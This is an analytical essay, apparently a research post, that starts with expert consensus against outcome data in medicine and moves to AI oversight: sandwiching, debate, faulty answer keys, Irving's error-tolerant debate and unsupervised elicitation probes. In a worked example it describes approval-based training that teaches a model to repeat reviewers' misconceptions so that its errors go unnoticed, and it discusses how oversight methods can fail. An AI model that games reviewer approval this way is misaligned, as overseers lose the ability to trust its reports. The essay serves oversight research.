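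The comparison of shifts cannot show whether testing would also have benefited patients whom no shift would have tested. Even the quarter of shifts that tested most often tested only about 32% of the highest-risk patients.

Experts are right to be suspicious of a single surprising result, but they can also use chance as an excuse to keep a false belief. The cardiologist John Hampton describes an example in the James Lind Library. In 1980 his team began a small trial of lorcainide, which is similar to the two drugs that were later stopped in the larger trial. Lorcainide suppressed dangerous heart rhythms, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of the 47 who took a placebo.

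If the drug had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have occurred less than 2% of the time. Hampton's team nevertheless attributed it to chance, because they had not planned to study deaths and saw no pattern in their causes. This was defensible for one small trial, since researchers who look at enough outcomes will find some large differences by luck. But nobody followed up on the result. Several journals rejected the paper, and it did not appear until 1993.

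A developer can guard against both mistakes by deciding in advance which outcome matters and how large a difference would count, then checking the result in new data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of their analysis on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients and again found both too much and too little testing. They could not repeat the comparison of shifts, because the insurance records did not show when patients arrived.

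Cardiologists had some feedback on the harm antiarrhythmic drugs could do. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey of 65 university cardiologists, 98% had seen one of these drugs make a patient's heart rhythm worse. Cardiologists also disagreed about treatment. In another survey, about half of respondents said they would give such drugs to patients like those in the trial.

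But the cardiologists could not see how the same patients would have done without the drugs. If a doctor had given the drugs to 50 patients like those in the trial, about four would have died within ten months on average, compared with about two without the drugs. Some heart attack survivors die whatever their doctor does, so two extra deaths would have been easy to miss. Doctors can learn from experience when the feedback is better. Emergency doctors with more years of practice matched their tests to patients' risks more closely, although experience may not be the reason.

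**Is the question one of fact?** Outcome data can show that a doctor misjudged a patient's chance of having a blocked artery, but they can't alone determine whether to test for it, because that also depends on how much a year of life is worth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved. Someone who valued a year of life at $400,000 would call fewer of those tests wasteful without disputing the data.

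### Ten experts against 100 patients

Developers can rarely be certain about any of these points, so they need a way to weigh the experts' agreement against the outcomes. They can use the likelihood ratio, which also measures how strongly a medical test result should change a doctor's mind.

Suppose ten doctors all say that a certain mark on the skin raises the rate of a disease from 20% to 40%. A sceptic thinks the mark is irrelevant and the rate stays at 20%. Each doctor is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if the sceptic is right, so each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the doctors' errors were independent, the developer could multiply the ratios:

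4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

Ten independent opinions would therefore favour the doctors' claim by about 1,000,000 to 1. But suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because they all trained from the same textbook. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the ten doctors then count as only about 1.6:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6

4¹·⁵⁶ ≈ 9

Their agreement is now worth only about 9 to 1.

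The developer then checks 100 people who have the mark and finds that 21 of them have the disease. To see how strongly this favours the sceptic, divide the probability of the result at a rate of 20% by its probability at a rate of 40%:

(0.2 / 0.4)²¹ × (0.8 / 0.6)⁷⁹ ≈ 3,500

The data are about 3,500 times more likely if there is no effect than if the doctors are right. If the developer started with even odds, the data and the doctors' opinions together favour "no effect" by about 400 to 1. If the developer had wrongly treated the doctors' opinions as independent, the same data would have left the doctors' claim ahead by about 300 to 1, so the conclusion in this example depends on the assumption about shared errors.

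So far the developer has trusted the measure completely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it would show a rate of 20% whatever the truth. Doctors who noticed the mark might have treated those patients early, for example, and so prevented the extra cases. Even if the mark really does double the risk, the developer then has at least a 10% chance of getting data that look exactly like "no effect". The likelihood ratio becomes

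1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 3,500) ≈ 10

A larger sample would not help. If the developer checked 1,000 people and found 210 cases, the 3,500 would grow enormously, but the ratio still could not exceed 10, which leaves the odds almost even against the doctors' 9 to 1. Cutting the chance of a faulty measure from 10% to 1% would raise the ratio to about 97. The developer should therefore spend money on checking the measure before collecting more of the same data.

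Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that the same limit applies to witnesses who agree. In their example, a witness picks the suspect out of a police line-up 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent, a likelihood ratio of about 4, like each doctor's. But there is also a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain.

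Once enough witnesses have identified the same suspect, further agreement makes guilt less likely, because good witnesses should sometimes disagree and prolonged unanimity suggests a bad line-up. Gunn and colleagues point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had voted to condemn.

The doctors' agreement has a similar limit. If there is a 10% chance that all ten are repeating a textbook that would have made the claim whether or not it was true, their agreement can favor the claim by at most 10 to 1. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an estimate of a very unlikely disaster is suspect when the probability it gives is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. A developer should be equally suspicious of odds of 1,000,000 to 1 from experts and 3,500 to 1 from data.

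These figures are approximate because the formula for the effective number of judges describes how errors in numerical estimates average out, and here it is applied to yes-or-no opinions. Suppose each doctor is right 80% of the time. If there is a 60% chance that all ten repeat the same source, and otherwise they judge independently, their agreement favors their view by about 4 to 1. If each doctor separately has a 77% chance of repeating the source, it favors their view by about 18 to 1. The correlation is 0.6 in both cases. Either figure is far too small to outweigh 3,500 to 1, but if the measure had a 10% chance of being faulty, the difference would determine whether the doctors or the outcome data should prevail.

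The calculation also compares only two possibilities, that the mark has no effect and that it doubles the risk. If the mark raised the rate to 25% instead of 40%, finding 21 cases in 100 people would favour "no effect" by only about 1.5 to 1. The data are strong evidence against a doubling of the risk, but very weak evidence against a small increase.

### Questions that outcomes cannot decide

Suppose a developer wants a model to recommend prison sentences. If researchers can find comparable burglars, records might show whether those who serve three years reoffend less often than those who serve one. But the records cannot establish how much punishment a burglar deserves, or how much weight a judge should give to the victim's loss and the burglar's children. Reoffending rates therefore could not disprove a consensus among judges that two years is a just sentence.

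The judges could still be wrong about facts their view depends on. If they chose two years because they believed shorter sentences lead to more crime, the records could undermine that reason. A developer can ask judges separately how likely the defendant is to reoffend and what sentence is fair, then use outcome data to correct their answers to the first question without replacing their opinions on the second.

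### Cases that need a trial first

Outcome data can also support the experts' mistake. Maloney explains that several studies before the heart drug trial had found that patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die. This was true, but it was consistent both with the theory that suppressing the beats would save lives and with the theory that the beats were only a sign of a damaged heart. A developer who compared the cardiologists' opinions with the data from those studies would have found nothing to correct.

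The records showed who was likely to die, but the doctors needed to know what would happen if they gave the drug. When a label is meant to indicate which action will help, a prediction of who will do badly is not enough to override or confirm the experts' view. The safest way to find out whether a treatment helps is a randomized trial, because it assigns treatment by chance.

In the knee study, using the model's scores instead of radiologists' grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement from 11% to 22%. These patients are in severe pain, and their X-rays contain something that predicts it. But nobody has tested whether surgery would relieve their pain as well as it does for patients whose X-rays look worse to a radiologist. A developer could reasonably use the model to question the grades, but should wait for a trial before training another model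 to recommend surgery.

The evidence on heart attack tests is stronger because it compares outcomes across shifts in which similar patients had different chances of being tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider their case as strong as it could be without a randomized trial. In such a trial, researchers could alert doctors to a random half of the high-risk patients about to be sent home untested, then compare deaths in the two halves.

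Trials can be slow and dangerous, and in this one some patients died because of the heart drugs they were given. But doctors were already giving the same drugs to many other people, and without a comparison group they might have continued for years. The interim results had not shown a significant increase in deaths from a third drug, moricizine, so the investigators kept testing it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they eventually stopped that part of the trial early too, because too many patients taking moricizine were dying of heart problems.

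## Oversight experiments that use experts as the answer key

Researchers who test scalable oversight methods usually compare people's judgements of an AI system's answers with a key that experts wrote or checked. If the people share a misconception with the experts, the researchers will count the resulting mistaken judgements as correct.

### Sandwiching and debate

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a way to study the oversight of very capable models before anyone has built them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than most people but worse than experts, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only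 at the end.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. They can't ask a clinician or read the medical literature. Clinicians then check the advice. With future models, everyone may be in the non-experts' position, but with nobody able to catch their mistakes.

The design assumes that the experts are right. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, so a non-expert who correctly disagreed with the clinicians would be marked wrong.

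"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" replaced the experts in its own experiment with the answer keys of two existing tests, the exam collection MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. On QuALITY, people had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it all. On both tests, they could ask a language model anything they liked before answering.

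| Share of answers that matched the key | People alone | Model alone, at its best | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 67% | 77% |

These results were encouraging because people using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. But the figures for each test come from only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth who had done far better unaided than the others. Participants also saw the keyed answer after each question, which would not happen in real oversight.

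Another method is *debate*, proposed in 2018, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Its inventors hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a model rewarded for winning would learn to be honest. In most experiments, researchers assign one debater the answer from the answer key and the other a different answer, then count how often the judge picks the key's answer. They therefore treat whichever debater has the key's answer as the honest one.

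### Whether people were checking the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts of Bowman's experiment. On MMLU, people sent the model fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on questions they got wrong (5.6). If people had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model, one might expect the opposite. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people partly relied on a simpler strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

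This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting about 55 right. The model gets 26 of those 40 right and 39 of the other 60, for a total of 65. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the others, the pair gets 79 right, although the person never examined the model's reasoning. A better model might also get all 40 right, and then the pair would do no better than the model alone.

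The transcripts are only suggestive, because people may have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, probably because people who had not read the story rarely knew the answer. But if people do use this strategy, it will fail badly on misconceptions. For example, a detective who is sure that liars look away would see no need to ask the model.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, using two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few of the participants could answer the questions unaided. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of them when the researchers asked it directly. People who chatted with it were right on 69%, significantly less often than the model alone. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers, a one-round debate, and were right on 73%, which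 was not significantly different from the model alone.

The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. This is promising because oversight is meant to catch those cases, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

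In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

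GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. People with the list were right on 73% of the questions and people without it on 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

On average, people's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But Recchia and colleagues see a common theme in people's explanations, which is that finding nothing to contradict GPT-4 made them surer it was right. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed" it. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

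The lists may have failed because their suggestions were weak. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The extended version also describes ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They answered 73% of the questions correctly on average, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. The group was too small to show that seeing GPT-4's answers made people less accurate, but the results suggest that some people could have done much better than they would by deferring to GPT-4.

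Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and say that one can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from their results. Both models are also far weaker than current ones. A better model would be wrong less often, so people would have even more reason to trust it when it was wrong.

"Wrong" here means that GPT-4's answer differed from the answer key. The law and surgery questions came from a bar exam guide and a surgery textbook, and experts checked the reworded versions. One expert wrote the Lojban questions and another checked them. A few of GPT-4's 12 "wrong" answers might still have been right, but probably too few to explain the result.

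### What a shared misconception does to the score

Suppose an oversight experiment has 100 questions with two options each, and the experts' key is wrong on 10 of them. One judge gives the experts' answer every time. Another answers those 10 correctly but makes 5 mistakes on the rest.

| | Judge who copies the experts | Judge who sees past their error |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the key on the 90 sound questions | 90 | 85 |
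| Matches with the key on the 10 faulty questions | 10 | 0 |
| Score | 100 | 85 |
| Questions answered correctly | 90 | 95 |

The better judge scores 15 points lower. In general, if the key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, and a judge is right on a share *w* of those, then

score − true accuracy = *e*(1 − 2*w*)

A judge who shares the experts' misconception has a *w* near 0, so their score is too high, while a judge who is usually right where the experts are wrong scores too low.

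Faulty keys do less harm if the judges' errors are unrelated to the experts'. A judge who is right on 75% of the questions, faulty ones included, would score 70%, and one who is right on 80% would score 74%. Both scores are too low, but a researcher could still tell which judge was better.

The comparison can fail if an oversight method helps people overcome the misconception. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy on the 10 faulty questions from 10% to 60% and leaves it at 75% on the other 90. Their true accuracy rises from 68.5% to 73.5%, but their score against the experts' answers falls from 76.5% to 71.5%, so the researcher would conclude that debate had made them less accurate.

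### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judges' accuracy is the wrong measure even with a perfect key. A judge who believed everything a model said would score well as long as the model was usually honest, but would provide no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. Their *agent score difference* is

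log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model argues for that one. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because the judge may hear different arguments in each case.

If the judge believes the truthful model with 80% probability and the lying model with 60%, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive difference means that a model does better by being honest. For a judge who believes everything, the difference is log 1 − log 1, or 0, which correctly reflects that this judge gives a model no reason to be honest.

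Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test on school arithmetic problems, with a language model as the judge. Debate had the highest agent score difference of the methods they tried. When the judge instead talked to a single model, the difference was lower than when the judge heard no arguments.

The measure depends on the key more directly than accuracy does, because the researcher uses the key to tell each model which answer to defend. If the key is wrong, the model instructed to tell the truth will defend the false answer. The 80% and the 60% then swap and the result becomes −0.29, so on that question a method that rewards honesty will seem to reward lying.

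A shared misconception causes the opposite problem. Suppose the judge gives the true answer only a 30% probability after hearing the case for it, but gives the experts' false answer 80% after hearing the case for that. The real difference is −0.98, but the researcher will record +0.98. If 10 questions out of 100 are like this and the other 90 have a difference of 0.29, the recorded average will be 0.36 instead of the true 0.16. A developer who trained models this way would reward them for repeating the misconception.

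### What the answer keys rest on

A simple answer key does not show whether a judge rejected a flawed argument for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides five datasets of long solutions and arguments, most with notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Researchers can use these notes to test whether a judge found the real flaw. The datasets' answers rest on very different kinds of evidence.

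| Dataset | Basis of the answers |
|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mainly mathematics and science) | Experts' worked solutions, with errors that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers checked |
| Python650 (programming) | Test cases, then two programmers' judgements |
| CELS (law, surgery, Lojban) | An exam guide, a textbook and a grammar-checking program, with at least two experts reviewing every sentence of the arguments |
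| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | The question-writers' answers, which other specialists reviewed |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | A medical exam's answer key and two clinicians' opinions |

The inserted errors are known because they were added deliberately, and a program that fails a valid test is faulty whatever programmers think of it. The medical answers are much less certain. Two clinicians answered each of the 319 questions, spending a median of 29 minutes on each, and on 97 questions neither chose the answer in the key. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the clinicians, who were mostly based in Britain, may have followed different standards from those of the American exam.

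The researchers marked those 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222, which probably removed some faulty answers. But a question counted as reliable if at least one of the two clinicians agreed with the key, so a misconception common among doctors would easily have passed this check.

*FindTheFlaws* also found that almost all the models tested judged the medical solutions better than an individual clinician did. This is a problem for sandwiching, which needs experts who are better than the model. As models overtake experts in more fields, the expert will more often be wrong when the two disagree.

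*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to debate. Two models that have given different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either can change its answer. A weaker model then acts as the judge. Judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with this method and 49.2% with debate.

This is a large improvement, but the judges contributed little to it. When the two models reached agreement, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always siding with the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. The method may help models correct each other, but the study, which had no human participants, provides little evidence that it helps a weaker judge oversee them.

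The reference answers came from GPQA, a larger benchmark called SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, whose answer key contains many errors. Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which exactly one of the two models matched the key. Suppose the key contains a misconception and the model that disagrees with it is right. Jiang and colleagues would then count agreement on the true answer as an "agreement trap", their term for agreement on a wrong answer, and agreement on the misconception as a success. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a well-defined ground truth for every disagreement.

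### Whether the answers can be checked

A defender of these experiments could argue that experts' beliefs hardly matter, because anyone with enough skill can check the answers to most benchmark questions. This argument holds for mathematics, programming and much of physics, where a proof, a test or a derivation can show that every expert is wrong. It also holds for QuALITY, because anyone can read the story.

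Using experts as the answer key works less well for law and medicine. A lawyer can look up whether a rule of evidence admits a statement, but not whether a nervous witness is lying. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but doctors may not know which treatment helps until someone runs a trial. In 1988, a medical exam might have marked encainide as the right treatment for frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. A sandwiching experiment that used that exam as its answer key would have counted a non-expert who recommended the drug as a success.

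The reply fails for forecasts that have not yet resolved, and for detecting lies from behaviour unless the researcher knows who lied. Even when an answer can be checked, somebody has to check it. For example, the wrong answer about the weight on a spring stayed in the key until a physicist worked through the question.

Researchers have good reason to start with checkable questions, because they could not score their experiments otherwise. But people will most need oversight methods for questions they cannot check, and success on arithmetic problems is weak evidence that a method will work on those. Researchers have designed some versions of debate to tolerate human error, but they would need a correct answer key to show that these versions work.

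A researcher could test oversight on a shared misconception by using experts as judges instead of as the answer key, which none of these experiments did. For example, she could tell half the speakers in a set of interviews to lie, then have two models debate each clip in front of experienced detectives. Because she would know who had lied, she could see whether the debate led the detectives to stop treating averted gaze as a sign of lying or only gave them better arguments for doing so.

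## Overseeing AI when neither experts nor outcomes can settle the answer

On some questions, a developer has reason to doubt the experts but no outcome to check their answers against. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute described a class of such problems, which they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nearly everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, for example, even though few people could define exactly what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgement of the answers is also systematically flawed.

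The main example is deciding whether to trust a new AI system. Researchers cannot directly observe how it would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how strong that evidence is.

Scientists have often corrected shared errors by waiting for better evidence. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They eventually gave up the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and the delay did little harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is trustworthy, they may discover their mistake through a catastrophe. The safety board of the heart drug trial could stop the drugs once too many patients had died, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get a similar chance to intervene.

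### How training on approval hides errors

Developers could train AI systems to do this research by rewarding reports that human reviewers approve. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, and in 50 of them a shared misconception leads the reviewers to favor a false answer. The reviewers judge the other 950 correctly. Before training, the model gets 90 of those 950 wrong and gives the reviewers' false answer in 10 of the 50. The reviewers reject the 90 wrong reports and the 40 that correctly contradict their belief. After training, the model gets only 9 of the 950 wrong but gives the false answer in all 50.

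| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the reviewers approve | 870 | 991 |
| Correct reports | 900 | 941 |
| Wrong reports | 100 | 59 |
| Wrong reports the reviewers approve | 10 | 50 |

The training made the model right more often, but reviewers now miss 85% of its errors, up from 10%. To the reviewers, a 99% approval rate looks like nearly perfect work.

Bowkis and colleagues add that a model may make mistakes no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the system being tested.

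Correct reports can mislead people too. If ten papers each suggest that a system is safe but all rest on the same unproven theory of how AI models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine such evidence.

### Letting a debater overrule the human

Random mistakes by human judges should wash out over the course of training, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), so the main worry is systematic error. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a way to make debate safer when people are wrong about some questions and nobody knows which. Geoffrey Irving is one of the inventors of debate and also worked on the paper about fuzzy tasks. His proposal works as follows:

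1. Imagine a very long procedure that would give a safe answer if someone carried it out in full. It breaks a hard question into smaller ones and asks a human the smallest. Nobody can afford to run all of it, so a debate covers only part.
2. Treat the human as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers.
3. Assume that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, μ.
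4. Let one model, Alice, argue that a statement is true, and let another, Bob, try to defeat the argument. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate asks the human one of these questions, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

If both models had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when some argument for the statement would still hold despite errors on any set of questions that small. Irving is less sure what happens under realistic computing limits.

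Suppose Alice argues that a suspect lied about where he was, and ε is 2%. If questions about what averted gaze means make up 1% of the distribution, Bob can overrule the human on all of them. Alice therefore cannot win by pointing out that the suspect looked away, even if every detective would agree that this is a sign of lying. She could still win with phone records and a shop receipt that each contradict the suspect's story, as long as questions about these two kinds of evidence together make up more than the remaining 1%.

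This would protect the debate from the detectives' misconception without anyone having to identify it first. But Alice will also lose some debates about true statements, when the only good argument depends on a narrow set of questions, so her losing does not show that the statement is false.

A list of every question to reject would be far too long for Bob to write out. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question separately. Someone could then test the copy on a random sample of questions from the distribution to check that it does not reject too many. But the copy would have to think through much of the debate in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this.

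### Arguments that depend on every answer being right

Other researchers have worked out more precisely which arguments can survive a few wrong answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If fewer than half really do, then Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from Alice's two thirds, the chance of finding a false one is at least

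(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Ten such picks would find at least one false paper about 94% of the time. But if Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In Li and colleagues' version of debate, Bob wins by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

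This protects against a debater who lies about the papers, but it fails if the judge misjudges them. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers appear to support the claim, but 30 of those use a flawed method that every expert trusts. Only 36 papers really support the claim, so it is false. Bob has a 45% chance of picking a flawed paper, but the judge will call it sound. Irving's version could help if questions about the flawed method made up a small enough share of the distribution, because Bob could then overrule every answer to them.

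In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that a single model can sometimes prove its answer to a human without an opponent. One of their methods also requires that the result stay the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong. They suggest that developers could achieve this by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should correct careless mistakes but not shared misconceptions.

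### Ordinary questions and the questions debates end on

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but whether this holds depends on which questions we count. He warns that the questions trained debaters end up asking people could be very different from the ones people normally face.

Suppose a misconception covers 1% of ordinary questions, and people get all of those wrong and the rest right, so they are 99% accurate. But a model defending a false claim has an incentive to steer the debate towards the misconception. If 40% of debates end on a question the misconception covers, the same people are only 60% accurate on the questions that decide debates.

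If Bob can overrule the answers to 2% of ordinary questions, he can overrule the answer to every question the misconception covers. False claims that depend on the misconception will then lose, but true claims that depend on those questions cannot win, so the debate leaves them unsettled.

If the 2% instead refers to the questions on which debates end, the protocol's guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that people are wrong on at most 2% of these questions and they are wrong on 40%. Bob can overrule only one in twenty of the wrong answers, so false claims can win. A developer could raise the limit to 40%, but few arguments would survive if Bob could overrule that many answers.

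The developer can easily find the distribution of questions the trained debaters ask by recording them. Ordinary questions are harder to define, although people are more likely to be reliable on them.

### Measuring the error rate without the answers

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, asked in a comment on Irving's proposal how anyone could check the value of ε by experiment. Many of the questions that matter have no ground truth to compare people's answers against.

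Irving gave two replies. First, people can sometimes answer more accurately with more time, more expertise and larger teams, so researchers could compare these more careful answers with ordinary ones. If the two sets differ on 3% of questions, and the careful answers are correct where they differ, then the ordinary answers are wrong on at least 3%. They may be wrong on many more, because a larger team of detectives with a week to think might still believe that liars look away. The comparison therefore gives a lower bound on ε, but safety depends on an upper bound. Seed questions could expose some shared errors, but only on topics where somebody knows the answers.

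Irving also replied that developers could choose ε by what is useful. They would raise it until debates stopped making progress on a task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It gives developers as much protection as they can get while debates still make progress, but no reason to think it is enough.

Dai also worried that too few arguments would survive. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the distribution includes all possible programs, only a tiny fraction of its questions bear on any particular one. Bob could overrule every useful answer, and Alice could win only if she could prove the result without the oracle.

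Irving's two replies did not address this analogy. In the detectives' case, suppose all questions about detecting lies made up 0.5% of the distribution and Bob could overrule 1%. Alice could then never win an argument that relied on human judgement about lying. A developer could avoid this by counting only questions about lying, but would then have to assume that people are right about 99% of them, which is clearly false. Irving's method therefore seems most useful when an argument can draw on evidence from several fields in which people do not all make the same mistake.

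ε also treats all errors alike. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, pointed out that tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people make predictable ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claims that developers already know people judge unreliably. It leaves open how low the remaining systematic error must be.

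### Three methods that avoid human labels

Another approach avoids asking people the hard questions. A language model may contain knowledge that its human supervisors lack, and researchers have tried to extract its answers without labels for the task in question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes three such methods.

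*Contrast-consistent search*, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. A researcher gives the model each statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the activations. She subtracts the average activation for each word, so that the difference between "yes" and "no" themselves mostly disappears. She then fits a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the answer is correct. Its probabilities for "yes" (*p*⁺) and "no" (*p*⁻) should make this quantity as small as possible:

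(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when the probe gives one of the answers a probability near 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, while one that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25.

But many things besides truth fit this pattern. A probe that detected averted gaze would score nearly perfectly if, whenever the speaker looked away, it gave "this man is lying" a probability of 0.95 and "this man is not lying" 0.05. A probe that got every answer backwards would score as well as one that got them all right, so the researcher still has to decide whether a high probability means "true" or "false".

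*Internal coherence maximization* (2025) searches for a set of true-or-false labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from one another. For small training sets, models trained on these labels have matched models trained on correct ones. But the ten detectives' labels would also do well on this test of coherence, because a model that had seen enough of them to notice the gaze rule could predict the rest.

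*Easy-to-hard generalization* uses labels only for easy questions that people can check. The developer trains a model or a probe on those and hopes it will also work on hard ones. But experts are usually right about easy questions, so "say what is true" and "say what experts believe" would produce the same labels, and the developer cannot tell from the training which rule the model has learned. The developer could add questions on which outcomes or experiments have proved the experts wrong, because the two rules give different answers to those.

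### What misled these methods

Canavan and colleagues tested versions of these methods on data where something other than truth stood out. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples, sees its own labels as examples and then labels everything again. Earlier work had found that the two methods have similar accuracy.

One experiment used school arithmetic problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one answer, which they chose at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when the researchers added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 points when they changed its tense.

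A professor's opinion is normally good evidence, so a model can reasonably take it into account. But here the opinion was worthless as evidence, and a method for finding out what a model knows should not depend on it. The result is especially worrying for misconceptions that experts share, because the professor would usually be wrong on those questions.

Another experiment used public statements, by politicians and others, whose truth was unrelated to whether they were left-wing or right-wing. When the question was about political leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than truth. When the question was whether the statements were true, nearly every method's labels still matched leaning better, and the only exceptions were some methods that combined many probes. Similarly, most methods' labels for online comments matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even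 when the question was about sexual content.

The methods also failed to detect questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. Ideally, a method would give confident scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the opinions. On a measure where 50% means equal confidence in both, none of the existing methods reached 60%.

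Another difficulty is that a developer may not know how many of the examples are true. Contrast-consistent search did worse when every arithmetic solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. Surprisingly, it did as well or better when every solution was incorrect.

Combining several probes, or mixing label-free training with easy questions, helped in some tests but not reliably. The experiments used Llama 3.1, which is much weaker than current models, and it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A stronger model would probably solve the arithmetic whatever the professor thought. But the problem would remain on questions that are hard for the stronger model, where the developer would have no correct labels for detecting the failure.

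Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on substitute questions whose answers somebody knows. These could be questions that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching, although the answer key would then include the experts' shared errors. They could also come from research finished after the model's training data ends. This second option seems better suited to misconceptions, especially if developers choose studies whose results surprised the experts. A method that leads people to such a result would have corrected a shared error at least once.

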